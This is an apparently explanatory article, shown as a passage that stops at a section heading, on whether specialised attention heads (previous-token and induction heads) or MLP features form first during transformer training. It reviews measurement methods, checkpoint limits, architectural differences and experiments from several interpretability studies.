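# Which forms first in transformer training: specialised attention heads or MLP features

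## Heads, MLP layers, and how their formation is dated

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Both start training with random weights and no recognisable function. Over billions of tokens, some heads develop consistent functions, while the MLP layers come to store associations and respond to identifiable properties of the text. Researchers have tried to establish which of these changes comes first.

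Sound observations can support either guess about whether attention heads or MLP layers form first, because the two guesses take different things as the sign that a component has formed. Networks tend to learn simple statistics before complicated ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports the same tendency in language models. The simplest relation between tokens is how often one follows another. A model can learn that from the current token alone, without any attention head, which suggests that MLP layers form first. The evidence for heads forming first is that the best-studied ones form in a short window early in training, whereas factual knowledge, which researchers usually locate in MLP layers, builds up slowly.

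### What the components do

A good model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". At first, each position holds only an embedding, a vector for its own token, so "Tower" could just as well refer to a tower in London or Tokyo. An attention head at "Tower" can copy information from "Eiffel". An MLP layer at "Tower" then receives a vector with information about both words and can add facts associated with the pair, such as the city. A later head can copy the city to "in", where it helps predict "Paris". Real models spread this work over many components, but this simplified example matches the division of labour that Barez and colleagues describe, in which attention mostly routes and combines information across positions while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

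Heads and MLP layers write to the same place. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds its output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. In the standard design a layer takes the stream h and computes, leaving out some rescaling,

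h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where Attn(h) is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. This additive structure also leaves a direct path from the embedding to the prediction that passes through no head and no MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues show that the direct path can represent bigram statistics by itself, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An early improvement in bigram predictions is therefore no proof that an MLP layer has learned anything.

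The MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix: MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. It applies the same computation at every position, using only that position's vector. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

A head's query-key weights determine where it attends, and its value and output weights determine what it copies. For positions i and j with stream vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the head computes a score xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ, and a softmax function turns the scores into attention shares Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the stream at position i. In the example, the query-key weights make the head at "Tower" attend to "Eiffel", and the value and output weights determine which information about "Eiffel" arrives and how it affects the prediction. The two sets of weights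 need not develop together, so early in training a head may attend to the right token but copy nothing useful from it.

### The induction circuit

Much of the work on timing concerns one small mechanism, the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the text contains A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens. The circuit predicts B, and it needs two heads in different layers:

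1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and writes into B's residual stream a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with those marks. The mark at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's value and output weights copy B and raise its probability as the next token.

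Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit makes "sat" a more likely next token. The rule works whichever tokens A and B are, so researchers test for it with nonsense sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. In copying, the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to.

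An earlier layer must write the mark into the residual stream before the induction head can use it. This fits with Elhage and colleagues finding induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their models had no MLP layers, so the basic circuit can form without them. This result doesn't establish whether MLP layers speed up or slow down the circuit's formation in a full transformer.

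### Four ways to date formation

The most common measure for heads is an attention-pattern score. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) ran models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens with a planted A B … A pattern. For each head, Xu divided the attention on the relevant target by a baseline for the other positions and called the ratio selectivity. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit when its induction selectivity reaches 50; the threshold for previous-token heads is 100. "Specialised" here means that a head puts far more attention on one kind of target than chance would produce.

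The date assigned to a head's formation depends on the chosen score threshold. When Xu replaced the true target with a random one in Pythia 1B, a model with 128 heads, the 99th percentile of the scores stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1 throughout training. At that much lower threshold, 20 heads already showed some induction pattern after 1,000 training steps and 33 did at the end, while only a handful pass the threshold of 50. A threshold also makes a gradual change look sudden. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many heads gradually took up induction-like behaviour and their combined effect produced a sharp jump in the model's performance.

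A high score shows that the query-key weights have become organised, but not that the model depends on the head. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so the attention looks strong while little information moves. Attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token, are the familiar case. MLP layers have no attention pattern, so they cannot be scored this way. If a study dates heads by attention and MLP layers by something else, any gap between the dates may come from the difference in measures rather than from the order in which they formed.

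Researchers can use ablation on attention heads and MLP layers in the same way. They set a component's output to zero, or to an uninformative value, and measure how much worse the model predicts. Repeating this at successive points in training shows when the model comes to depend on the component. Xu's ablations also showed that the attention score can miss heads that matter for induction. In OLMoE, a model whose MLP layers consist of many alternative sub-networks, one head attended to earlier copies of the current token and never scored above 1 for induction. Removing it cut accuracy on the induction test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Ablation can also understate a working component's role, because another component may cover for the missing one.

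A researcher can also compare a component's weights or activations with their values at the end of training, and date formation to the point where the similarity becomes high. This requires no theory of what the component does, which is an advantage with MLP layers. However, it dates when the component settles, which may not be when it becomes useful. Barez and colleagues report that feature directions keep drifting after their meaning is established, so a similarity measure can give a late date to a component that has worked for a long time. It can also give a misleadingly early date if some weights barely move from their random starting values.

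The remaining approach looks for features, which Barez and colleagues define as structures in a model's activation space that predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on its expression. Most methods look for a direction in that space. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This second network turns each activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. Its training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of too many features. To check whether a feature predicts a concept, people or other models examine the texts on which it is active and judge whether those texts share an identifiable property. To test for a causal effect, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature and observe the output.

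Following a feature through training is harder, because the same property may lie along a different direction a few thousand steps later. A sparse autoencoder trained on one saved copy of the model works poorly on another. Crosscoders get round this with a shared dictionary. For saved copies c = 1, 2, …, with activations h_c on the same text, a crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths,

z = ReLU(Σ_c W_in,c h_c + b),

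where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds each copy's activations separately as W_out,c z + b_c. Every feature thus has its own output vector for every copy. Where that vector has almost no length, the feature contributes nothing to the rebuilding, so its growth across copies gives the feature a date.

Sparse autoencoders can miss features, duplicate them, split one into several, and learn different dictionaries from different random starts, so a feature's absence from the dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The source of the activations also matters. Features in an MLP layer's output belong to that layer, but features in the residual stream may come from heads, MLP layers or the embedding, so dating them does not by itself show when the MLP layers' features formed.

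### How two measures can reverse the order

The following invented numbers describe one head and one MLP layer in the same model at four points in training. Ablation damage is a percentage of the damage at the end of training. Similarity compares the current weights with the final weights, where 1 means they are identical.

| Tokens seen | Head: ablation damage | MLP layer: ablation damage | Head: similarity | MLP layer: similarity |
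|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 billion | 60% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 billion | 90% | 70% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the threshold at half the final value, ablation dates the head to 2 billion tokens and the MLP layer to 4 billion, while similarity reverses these dates. Both results are valid because the head became useful while its weights were still changing, whereas the MLP layer's weights were close to their final direction before they contributed much to the model's performance. The order also depends on the threshold, since lowering it to 8% for ablation damage puts the MLP layer first, at 1 billion tokens.

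The date assigned to a single head's formation can depend on the measure used. Xu tracked the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B using induction selectivity and the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the head's output varies across test sequences. The participation ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. Induction selectivity was still only 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens, but was 172 at the next measurement, at 6.3 billion. The head's formation could therefore be dated to 0.54 or 6.3 billion tokens, a roughly twelvefold difference. Xu treats the participation ratio as a sign of specialised computation in general, so its early rise need not mean that induction had begun.

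### Checkpoints and tokens

All these measures depend on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The most used set comes from Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models released for this kind of research. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

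Each Pythia training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, at every model size. Step 512 therefore comes at about 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 at about 2.1 billion, and the final step at about 300 billion. OLMoE reached 20 billion tokens at step 5,000, or about 4 million per step, so tokens are a safer unit than steps for comparing model families. Percentages of training are also unreliable for comparison because runs differ in length. For example, 6 billion tokens is 2% of the run for Pythia 1B but 0.2% for OLMo 1B, an Allen Institute for AI model trained on about 3 trillion tokens.

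The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely a head's formation can be dated, and researchers often widen that gap by analysing only some of the checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads specialise in resolving ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model but only 20 for the 410-million one. Xu's main series for Pythia 1B skips from step 512 to step 3,000, and dates the first induction heads to step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens. But Xu's separate noise check included step 1,000, where the highest induction selectivity was already 125, so at least one head was well over the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens. If it was the same head as in the example above, the twelvefold gap between the two measures shrinks to about fourfold.

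Other models lack public checkpoints from early in training. The first is at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE. If a head or MLP feature is already present at that checkpoint, it formed by then, but the exact point is unknown. If both are present, the checkpoints do not show which formed first.

### Parallel and sequential layers

Pythia and OLMo also differ in how a layer is wired. The equations given earlier describe a sequential layer: the heads write to the residual stream, and the MLP layer then reads the updated stream. OLMo works this way. Xu classes OLMo 1B as a Llama-style model, after Meta's Llama family, and *PaPaformer* (2025), which builds on the same architecture, describes its layers as self-attention followed by the MLP layer. Pythia computes the two in parallel. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), on an earlier model with the same arrangement, gives the formula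 as

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + MLP(LN₂(x)),

where LN₁ and LN₂ are normalisation steps. Both parts read the same x, so the MLP layer receives nothing from the heads beside it. The reason for the design is speed, with a gain of about 15% in one implementation. Biderman and colleagues found that it cost their models no performance against others of equal size, but equal performance at the end does not imply the same order of learning on the way.

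The difference is clearest in the first layer. Pythia's first MLP layer receives only the embedding of the current token, which carries no position information because Pythia handles word order inside the attention computation. This layer can learn only about single tokens, so in "The Eiffel Tower is in" it can respond to "Tower" but not to "Eiffel Tower". The second layer's MLP is the first that can respond to the pair. In OLMo, the first MLP layer can do so once a head in that layer has learned to copy information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower". An MLP feature that depends on context may therefore need a head in the same layer to form first in OLMo, while in Pythia it can depend only on heads in earlier layers.

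Ablation results also depend on how the attention and MLP layers are connected. Removing a head from OLMo changes the input to the MLP layer in the same block, so the measured damage includes any effect this has on that MLP layer's output. In Pythia, removing a head affects only later blocks.

The model families differ in more than layer order. *OLMo* (2024) lists the removal of all bias terms and a normalisation step without learned parameters among its changes from the original transformer. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 depart further from Pythia. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), both normalise after each component instead of before it, and OLMo 3 also normalises queries and keys before computing attention, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large. Researchers use these scores to identify a head's specialisation, so if heads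 appear to specialise later in OLMo 3 than in Pythia, the cause could be the normalisation, the layer order, the training text or some mixture.

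## Previous-token and induction heads in small language models

Pythia and OLMo differ in several ways at once. Olsson and colleagues, whose work later studies of head formation build on, avoided this problem by training their own small transformers on the same text in the same order. The models had one to six layers, with one model at each depth that had MLP layers and one that did not. Training ran for about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint roughly every 50 million tokens, much closer together than most of Pythia's checkpoints. They also repeated these runs on a dataset of internet books, examined six models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters from another series, and trained a few models with a modified attention calculation. The study covered 34 models in total, each trained once.

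### A sudden improvement in the use of context

In-context learning is a model's ability to use context, which lets it predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At a difference of 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on geometric average.

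Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change.

The change is large enough to appear in the loss averaged over all text. This loss normally falls more and more slowly, but in this window it briefly falls faster, which leaves a bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions before and after the bump on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Afterwards the models were better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. They were worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", a mistake an induction head would cause because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

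The change is sharp, but its timing is known only roughly. Olsson and colleagues give 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main argument, but 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The larger models have only about 15 checkpoints each, saved each time the step count doubled. For those with up to 16 layers, the checkpoints near the window fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so the heads could have formed at almost any point between two of them. The small models' range also overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up, which gradually increased the size of the weight updates over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues don't think a scheduled change caused the bump, and the best evidence for this is an experiment in which they moved the bump.

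### Letting one layer do the work of two

In the ordinary circuit, the previous-token head's mark reaches the induction head through the key, the vector at each position that the head compares with the current token. Olsson and colleagues built the information about the preceding token into the attention calculation instead. In their "smeared key" models, the key kⱼ at position j becomes

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

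where α is a number that each head learns during training and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The closer σ(α) is to 0, the more the head matches on the preceding token.

With this change, a one-layer model went through the sudden improvement that an ordinary one-layer model never shows. A two-layer model improved earlier than an unmodified model with the same training schedule, so the schedule alone can't determine when the improvement happens. At least part of the delay in an ordinary transformer comes from the time it takes to make information about the previous token available. An MLP layer can't supply that information because it reads only one position.

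The experiment also helps answer an objection that Olsson and colleagues raise against their own interpretation, which is that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, with induction heads being only one of several mechanisms that appear together. A one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to combine with, yet it improved in the same way once it had smeared keys. This is good evidence that induction alone can produce the improvement in small models. In large models, which have many more heads, other mechanisms could still form at the same time and account for part of the improvement.

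### Models with and without MLP layers

MLP layers made little visible difference to the timing. Olsson and colleagues report essentially the same results for small models with MLP layers as for attention-only ones: all models with more than one layer developed induction heads and showed the same jump in the use of context. However, they give a single range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for all the small models, so a difference of several hundred million tokens between the two designs could go undetected. With one run per model, such a difference would also be hard to tell from the effect of different random starting weights.

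MLP layers make it harder to determine what induction heads contribute. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions to the prediction nearly add up, so removing a head gives a fair estimate of its share. By this test, induction heads account for almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models, from the start of the window to the end of training. The estimate is less reliable in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can also disrupt neurons that had little to do with its function. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the in-context score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

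A comment published with the paper reports a more exact test on two-layer attention-only models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention pattern of a previous-token head with one that always attends to the preceding token. This preserved 99% of the head's effect on the loss. A simple induction pattern preserved only about 65% of an induction head's effect, and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. The usual scores for induction heads therefore track the formation of only part of what these heads do.

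None of these experiments measured when anything inside an MLP layer formed, so they don't show whether the MLP layers already had features when the induction heads formed.

### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied what a model learns before its induction heads form. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's complexity, to divide the run into stages without looking at the heads, and then checked what had changed in each stage.

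The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Suppose one tries every small change to the weights and keeps those that raise the loss by no more than ε. The weight settings that remain fill a volume V(ε) around the current ones. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula has an additional logarithmic factor.) Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. For a model with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, because each weight contributes one half. If the loss were w₁² alone, w₂ could take any value without doing harm, and λ would be one half. For w₁² + w₂⁴ it is three quarters, since small changes in w₂ hardly affect the loss. The coefficient therefore works somewhat like a count of the weights in use, and a higher value means a more complex model.

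Hoogland and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They take many small random steps from a checkpoint, favouring low loss and staying near the starting point, and measure the average rise in loss. A larger rise gives a higher estimate. They then plot the estimates against the logarithm of training time, smooth the curve, and place a stage boundary at each plateau.

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, with L as the loss. This favours simple solutions when data is scarce and more accurate, complex ones as data accumulates. In an invented example, if one solution has a loss 0.02 lower than another but a λ 10 higher, the preference switches from the simpler solution to the more accurate one at about 4,200 examples. A plateau in λ would then mark a period when the model stays with one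 solution before moving to the next. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy.

They found five stages. Each training step covers 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which gives the following approximate dates:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens at the end | Main change | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Bigrams | Predictions come closest to the bigram statistics of the training text |
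| 2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on these sequences falls; removing position information starts to do harm |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token heads | Attention to the preceding token rises |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | Induction heads | Prefix matching and the use of context improve |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | Convergence | No further significant change found |

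Stages 3 and 4 overlap somewhat. Two first-layer heads increase their attention to the previous token throughout both stages, while two second-layer heads become induction heads during stage 4. Signs of the circuit also appear in stage 2, before either kind of head has its final attention pattern. The future induction heads begin to read from the part of the residual stream that the future previous-token heads write to. An attention score would not detect this preparation or show the order in which the circuit's separate weights develop.

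In Hoogland and colleagues' models, induction heads formed between 0.87 and 1.7 billion tokens into training. This overlaps with the range Olsson and colleagues found for small models and is consistent with Pythia 1B having at least one induction head by 2.1 billion tokens. The match is only approximate because Hoogland and colleagues used a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, compared with about 65,000 in the earlier work, so their tokens are shorter and a billion of them cover less text.

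The stage boundaries are less secure than the changes in the heads, which separate measurements confirm. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and models usually haven't reached one mid-training. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, smoothing and how flat a plateau must be. The first four stages recurred in five runs with different random seeds, although the last stage split further in three of them. It is unclear why the coefficient falls in stage 3. The model apparently becomes simpler as its previous-token heads develop, although the Bayesian analogy leads us to expect the coefficient to rise. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible.

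### Bigrams without MLP layers

The first stage matters most for the comparison with MLP layers, because the model learned bigrams in this stage despite having no MLP layers. At about step 900, its predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the bigram statistics. Until then, removing the position information barely changed the loss. Only the attention calculation uses that information in this model, so the heads were not yet doing much that depended on a token's position.

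The model probably stored bigrams mainly in the direct path from the embedding to the prediction. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) also describes this path as a known way for transformers to predict bigrams. A head that attends to the current token could have helped. The bigram measure can't separate these contributions, because it uses only the model's output. Either way, the run supports the earlier point that early bigram learning doesn't prove that an MLP layer is working.

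After the bigram stage, the model comes to resemble progressively deeper models as it trains. A model with no attention layers can learn only bigrams, a one-layer model can also use earlier tokens to predict some longer sequences, and induction normally requires two layers. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model for comparison. It reached its best bigram score at the same checkpoint as the two-layer model, step 900, when it also began to use position information and improve on longer sequences. Wang and colleagues found that the two models' behaviour starts to differ only around stage 3.

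The small vocabulary may make the bigram stage unusually distinct. With only 5,000 tokens, many words are split into pieces, and the model learns early to predict "ll" after "te" and "le" after "strugg". Hoogland and colleagues note that each bigram is rarer with a larger vocabulary. A model like Pythia may therefore learn bigrams over a longer period, with a less definite end.

In two experiments on artificial tasks, transformers learned a simpler solution before a better one. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer with MLP layers to estimate a linear relation from examples in its input. During about the first 1,000 of 500,000 steps, it learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, and then it learned to use them. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) studied models that had to infer from the context how often one token follows another. The models first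 used the frequencies of single tokens in the context, then switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The study also found evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. If the same is true of ordinary text, a component that learns simple statistics early could postpone induction heads, but neither experiment tested this on language.

### Heads that change their function

Wang and colleagues calculated the coefficient separately for each head in the same two-layer design, because the coefficient for a whole model can't show which head is changing. They varied one head's weights at a time and held all other weights fixed. The result indicates how much information the head's weights must contain for the model to reach its current loss.

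The heads' curves start out alike and then separate. When Wang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape, the groups matched the functions they had identified independently: previous-token heads, heads that attend to the current token, induction heads, and a large remainder they call multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four in this study, that may have gaps between them. Removing a multigram head mostly harms the prediction of such sequences. Wang and colleagues describe stage 2 as the period when the model learns multigrams, which include sequences with gaps as well as the adjacent ones that the earlier study measured.

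Induction heads end training with low coefficients, which fits with a short rule being enough to describe what they do. Multigram heads end with higher coefficients because they store many particular sequences. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams. The estimates are reliable only for ranking heads, since nobody knows the true values for a transformer.

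Measuring the loss on a different kind of text shows what a head has specialised in. The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on the general training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. When Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn, that head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The two heads also started to contribute to in-context learning at different times, so even one small model has no single date when induction heads form.

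The multigram heads form a circuit of their own. Until about the end of stage 3, heads in both layers appear to memorise simple multigrams independently. Afterwards the first-layer heads lose some of these and begin to pass information to the second-layer heads, which take on more complex patterns such as nested brackets. To test this, Wang and colleagues neutralised the first-layer multigram heads' output only where it entered one second-layer head that matches brackets. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets from about the time they expected the heads' function to change. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets without nesting. The weights connecting the multigram heads in the two layers also show a closer connection during stage 4, which is consistent with this account.

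Previous-token and induction heads also changed function during training. At step 8,500, the end of stage 3, heads that finished training in these roles were still helping to predict simple multigrams. The step at which such a head specialises can therefore be when it takes on its second function, thousands of steps after it first became useful. Any comparison with MLP layers must specify which function is being dated.

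A full transformer might not go through this earlier phase. MLP layers can also store associations between tokens, and if they stored the simple multigrams, the heads could become previous-token or induction heads without memorising so many sequences first. Competition with the MLP layers could equally slow the heads' development. Neither Hoogland and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a language model with MLP layers, and both worked with models of about three million parameters, so their results don't show which possibility is correct.

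## The order of learning inside the induction circuit

In small artificial tasks, where researchers can follow each set of weights separately, the induction head's own weights start to learn first and the previous-token head's attention develops last. Hoogland and colleagues, however, saw previous-token heads form in one stage of training and induction heads in the next, which suggests that an induction head can't begin to learn until a previous-token head exists. In the finished circuit, the induction head depends on a previous-token head, but this doesn't show which weights changed first during training.

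### A task with two kinds of bigram

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 256 characters. Most characters follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's text, but a few are "triggers". Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character, which is chosen at random for that sequence. If "q" is a trigger with output "m", then "m" follows every "q" in that sequence, but in the next sequence the output might be "t".

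A model can learn the ordinary bigrams from the training data as a whole, but to predict a trigger's output, it has to find where the trigger appeared earlier in the same sequence. A two-layer model with MLP layers predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model so that each matrix had one identifiable job. They used one head per layer, froze the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting values, and replaced the MLP layers with a single linear matrix after the second attention layer. They treat each trained matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors in the form

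W = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ,

where uᵢ is an input vector, vⱼ is an output vector and αᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them. If the input vectors have length one and are nearly at right angles, multiplying W by uᵢ returns mostly the outputs linked to uᵢ. Random vectors with many dimensions come close to this. In 128 dimensions, the number used here, the overlap between two of them is typically about 1/√128, or 0.09. The induction circuit needs three such memories:

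- The first layer's query-key weights link each position to the one before it.
- The second layer's query-key weights link each token to the mark that the first layer writes for "preceded by this token".
- The second layer's output weights link each attended token to a prediction of the same token.

### Learning from the output backwards

To find the order, Bietti and colleagues removed the linear matrix, trained only on the trigger outputs that the context makes predictable, and kept some matrices frozen for the first 300 steps. The query-key weights learned nothing unless the output weights had learned first. The output weights could learn the right links on their own, even while both heads still spread their attention almost evenly, but this wasn't enough for good predictions. The second layer's query-key weights learned more easily with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's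 did with the second layer's frozen. The circuit's parts therefore learn in roughly the reverse of the order in which information passes through them.

The reason lies in the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. Suppose the trigger "q" first appears at position 9, followed by its output "m" at position 10. When "q" appears again at position 100, the model must predict "m".

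1. **Output weights.** With untrained query-key weights, the second-layer head returns roughly the average of all the tokens in the context. When "m" is the right answer, it is certain to be in that average, while other tokens are there no more often than usual. The first update to the output weights is proportional to Σₖ uₖ(E[x | y = k] − E[x])ᵀ, where x is the average that the head returns, y is the right answer and uₖ is the output vector for token k. Anything in the context that doesn't vary with the answer cancels out, which leaves a link from each attended token to a prediction of itself. The predictions stay close to random, because the head copies all the other tokens as well.
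2. **The second layer's query-key weights.** Once the head can copy, more attention to position 10 would make "m" more likely. The head needs something that distinguishes this position, and the untrained first layer already provides it. At position 10 that layer averages over ten tokens, so "q" contributes a tenth of its output. Before position 9 the contribution is zero, and by position 50 it has fallen to a fiftieth. It is slightly larger at position 9 itself, but attending there would copy "q", which is the wrong answer. Across many sequences, the gradient therefore teaches the head to match the current token with traces of that token in the first layer's output.
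3. **The first layer's query-key weights.** The second-layer head now attends to everything from position 9 onwards, because all these positions contain some trace of "q". If position 10 attended only to position 9, its trace would be much stronger than the others. The gradient therefore favours attention to the preceding position, and a previous-token head forms.

An induction head can begin to learn before a previous-token head has formed, because an untrained head already supplies a weak version of the previous-token signal. To work well, the induction head needs the stronger signal from a formed previous-token head.

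Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps, one per matrix in this order, can build the circuit. The proof assumes unlimited data, a single trigger, uniform token frequencies and a vocabulary that is large relative to the sequence length. It shows that each step supplies a signal for the next, but not that ordinary training must follow the same order. The freezing experiment is better evidence that it must. A more realistic model, with trained embeddings, a nonlinear MLP layer and normalisation, gave similar learning curves.

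When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, the linear matrix learned ordinary bigrams faster than the heads learned induction. They measured this from the matrix's own predictions, which is more direct evidence than an improvement in the whole model's output. However, they froze the embeddings at random values, which prevents the direct path from storing bigrams as it can in a language model.

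The linear matrix may also have reduced how much the heads learned. When the trigger outputs followed the ordinary bigram statistics, the second layer's memories formed less well than when the outputs were uniformly random. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the linear matrix already predicted many of these outputs, leaving less error for the heads to learn from.

### The same circuit in language models

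Part of the conflict with the stages in language models comes from how heads were dated. Hoogland and colleagues dated them mainly by their attention, but a second-layer head whose weights already hold the right links will still spread its attention widely while the first layer's signal is weak. This fits the early preparation they found in future induction heads.

The order could also truly differ in ordinary text. In the freezing experiment, the loss covered only predictions that need the whole circuit, so attention to the previous token had no other use. In a language model, such attention can immediately help predict common three-token sequences. A previous-token head could therefore form for that purpose before the induction head's weights have learned anything.

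### Supplying part of the circuit in advance

If a lack of previous-token attention delays the circuit, providing that attention from the start should make induction appear much sooner. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matches one of the first two. The model must give that image's label. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising them doesn't help.

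The models had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. They first reached 50% accuracy by splitting their prediction between the two labels in the context. After a long plateau, accuracy jumped to over 99.9%.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they replaced a chosen activation with its ideal value at every training step while the rest of the network learned. Unlike ablation at a checkpoint, clamping shows how quickly the remaining parts learn when one part already works. They clamped activations instead of copying weights from a trained model because copying gave unreliable results. Models with different random initialisations write the same information along different directions in the residual stream, so the second layer learned much faster with a first layer trained from the same initialisation than with one trained from a different initialisation.

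The results below are for the strongest second-layer head:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Almost unchanged |
| Previous-token attention and the copying of its mark | Matching and copying the label | Jump lasting about 75,000 iterations |
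| Copying the label | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Attention to the correct label | Copying the label | Smooth |

Perfect previous-token attention on its own made almost no difference. A two-layer model did improve earlier in Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment, but smeared keys put information about the preceding token directly into the induction head's keys, so no head had to copy it through the residual stream. The closest equivalent in the table is the third row, where learning also sped up.

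Clamping every first-layer head to the previous token severely slowed learning. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help the second layer copy labels, and their ablations support this. When they removed the five first-layer heads that weren't previous-token heads but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%. First-layer heads can therefore contribute to induction without attending to the previous token.

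### What produces the sudden jump

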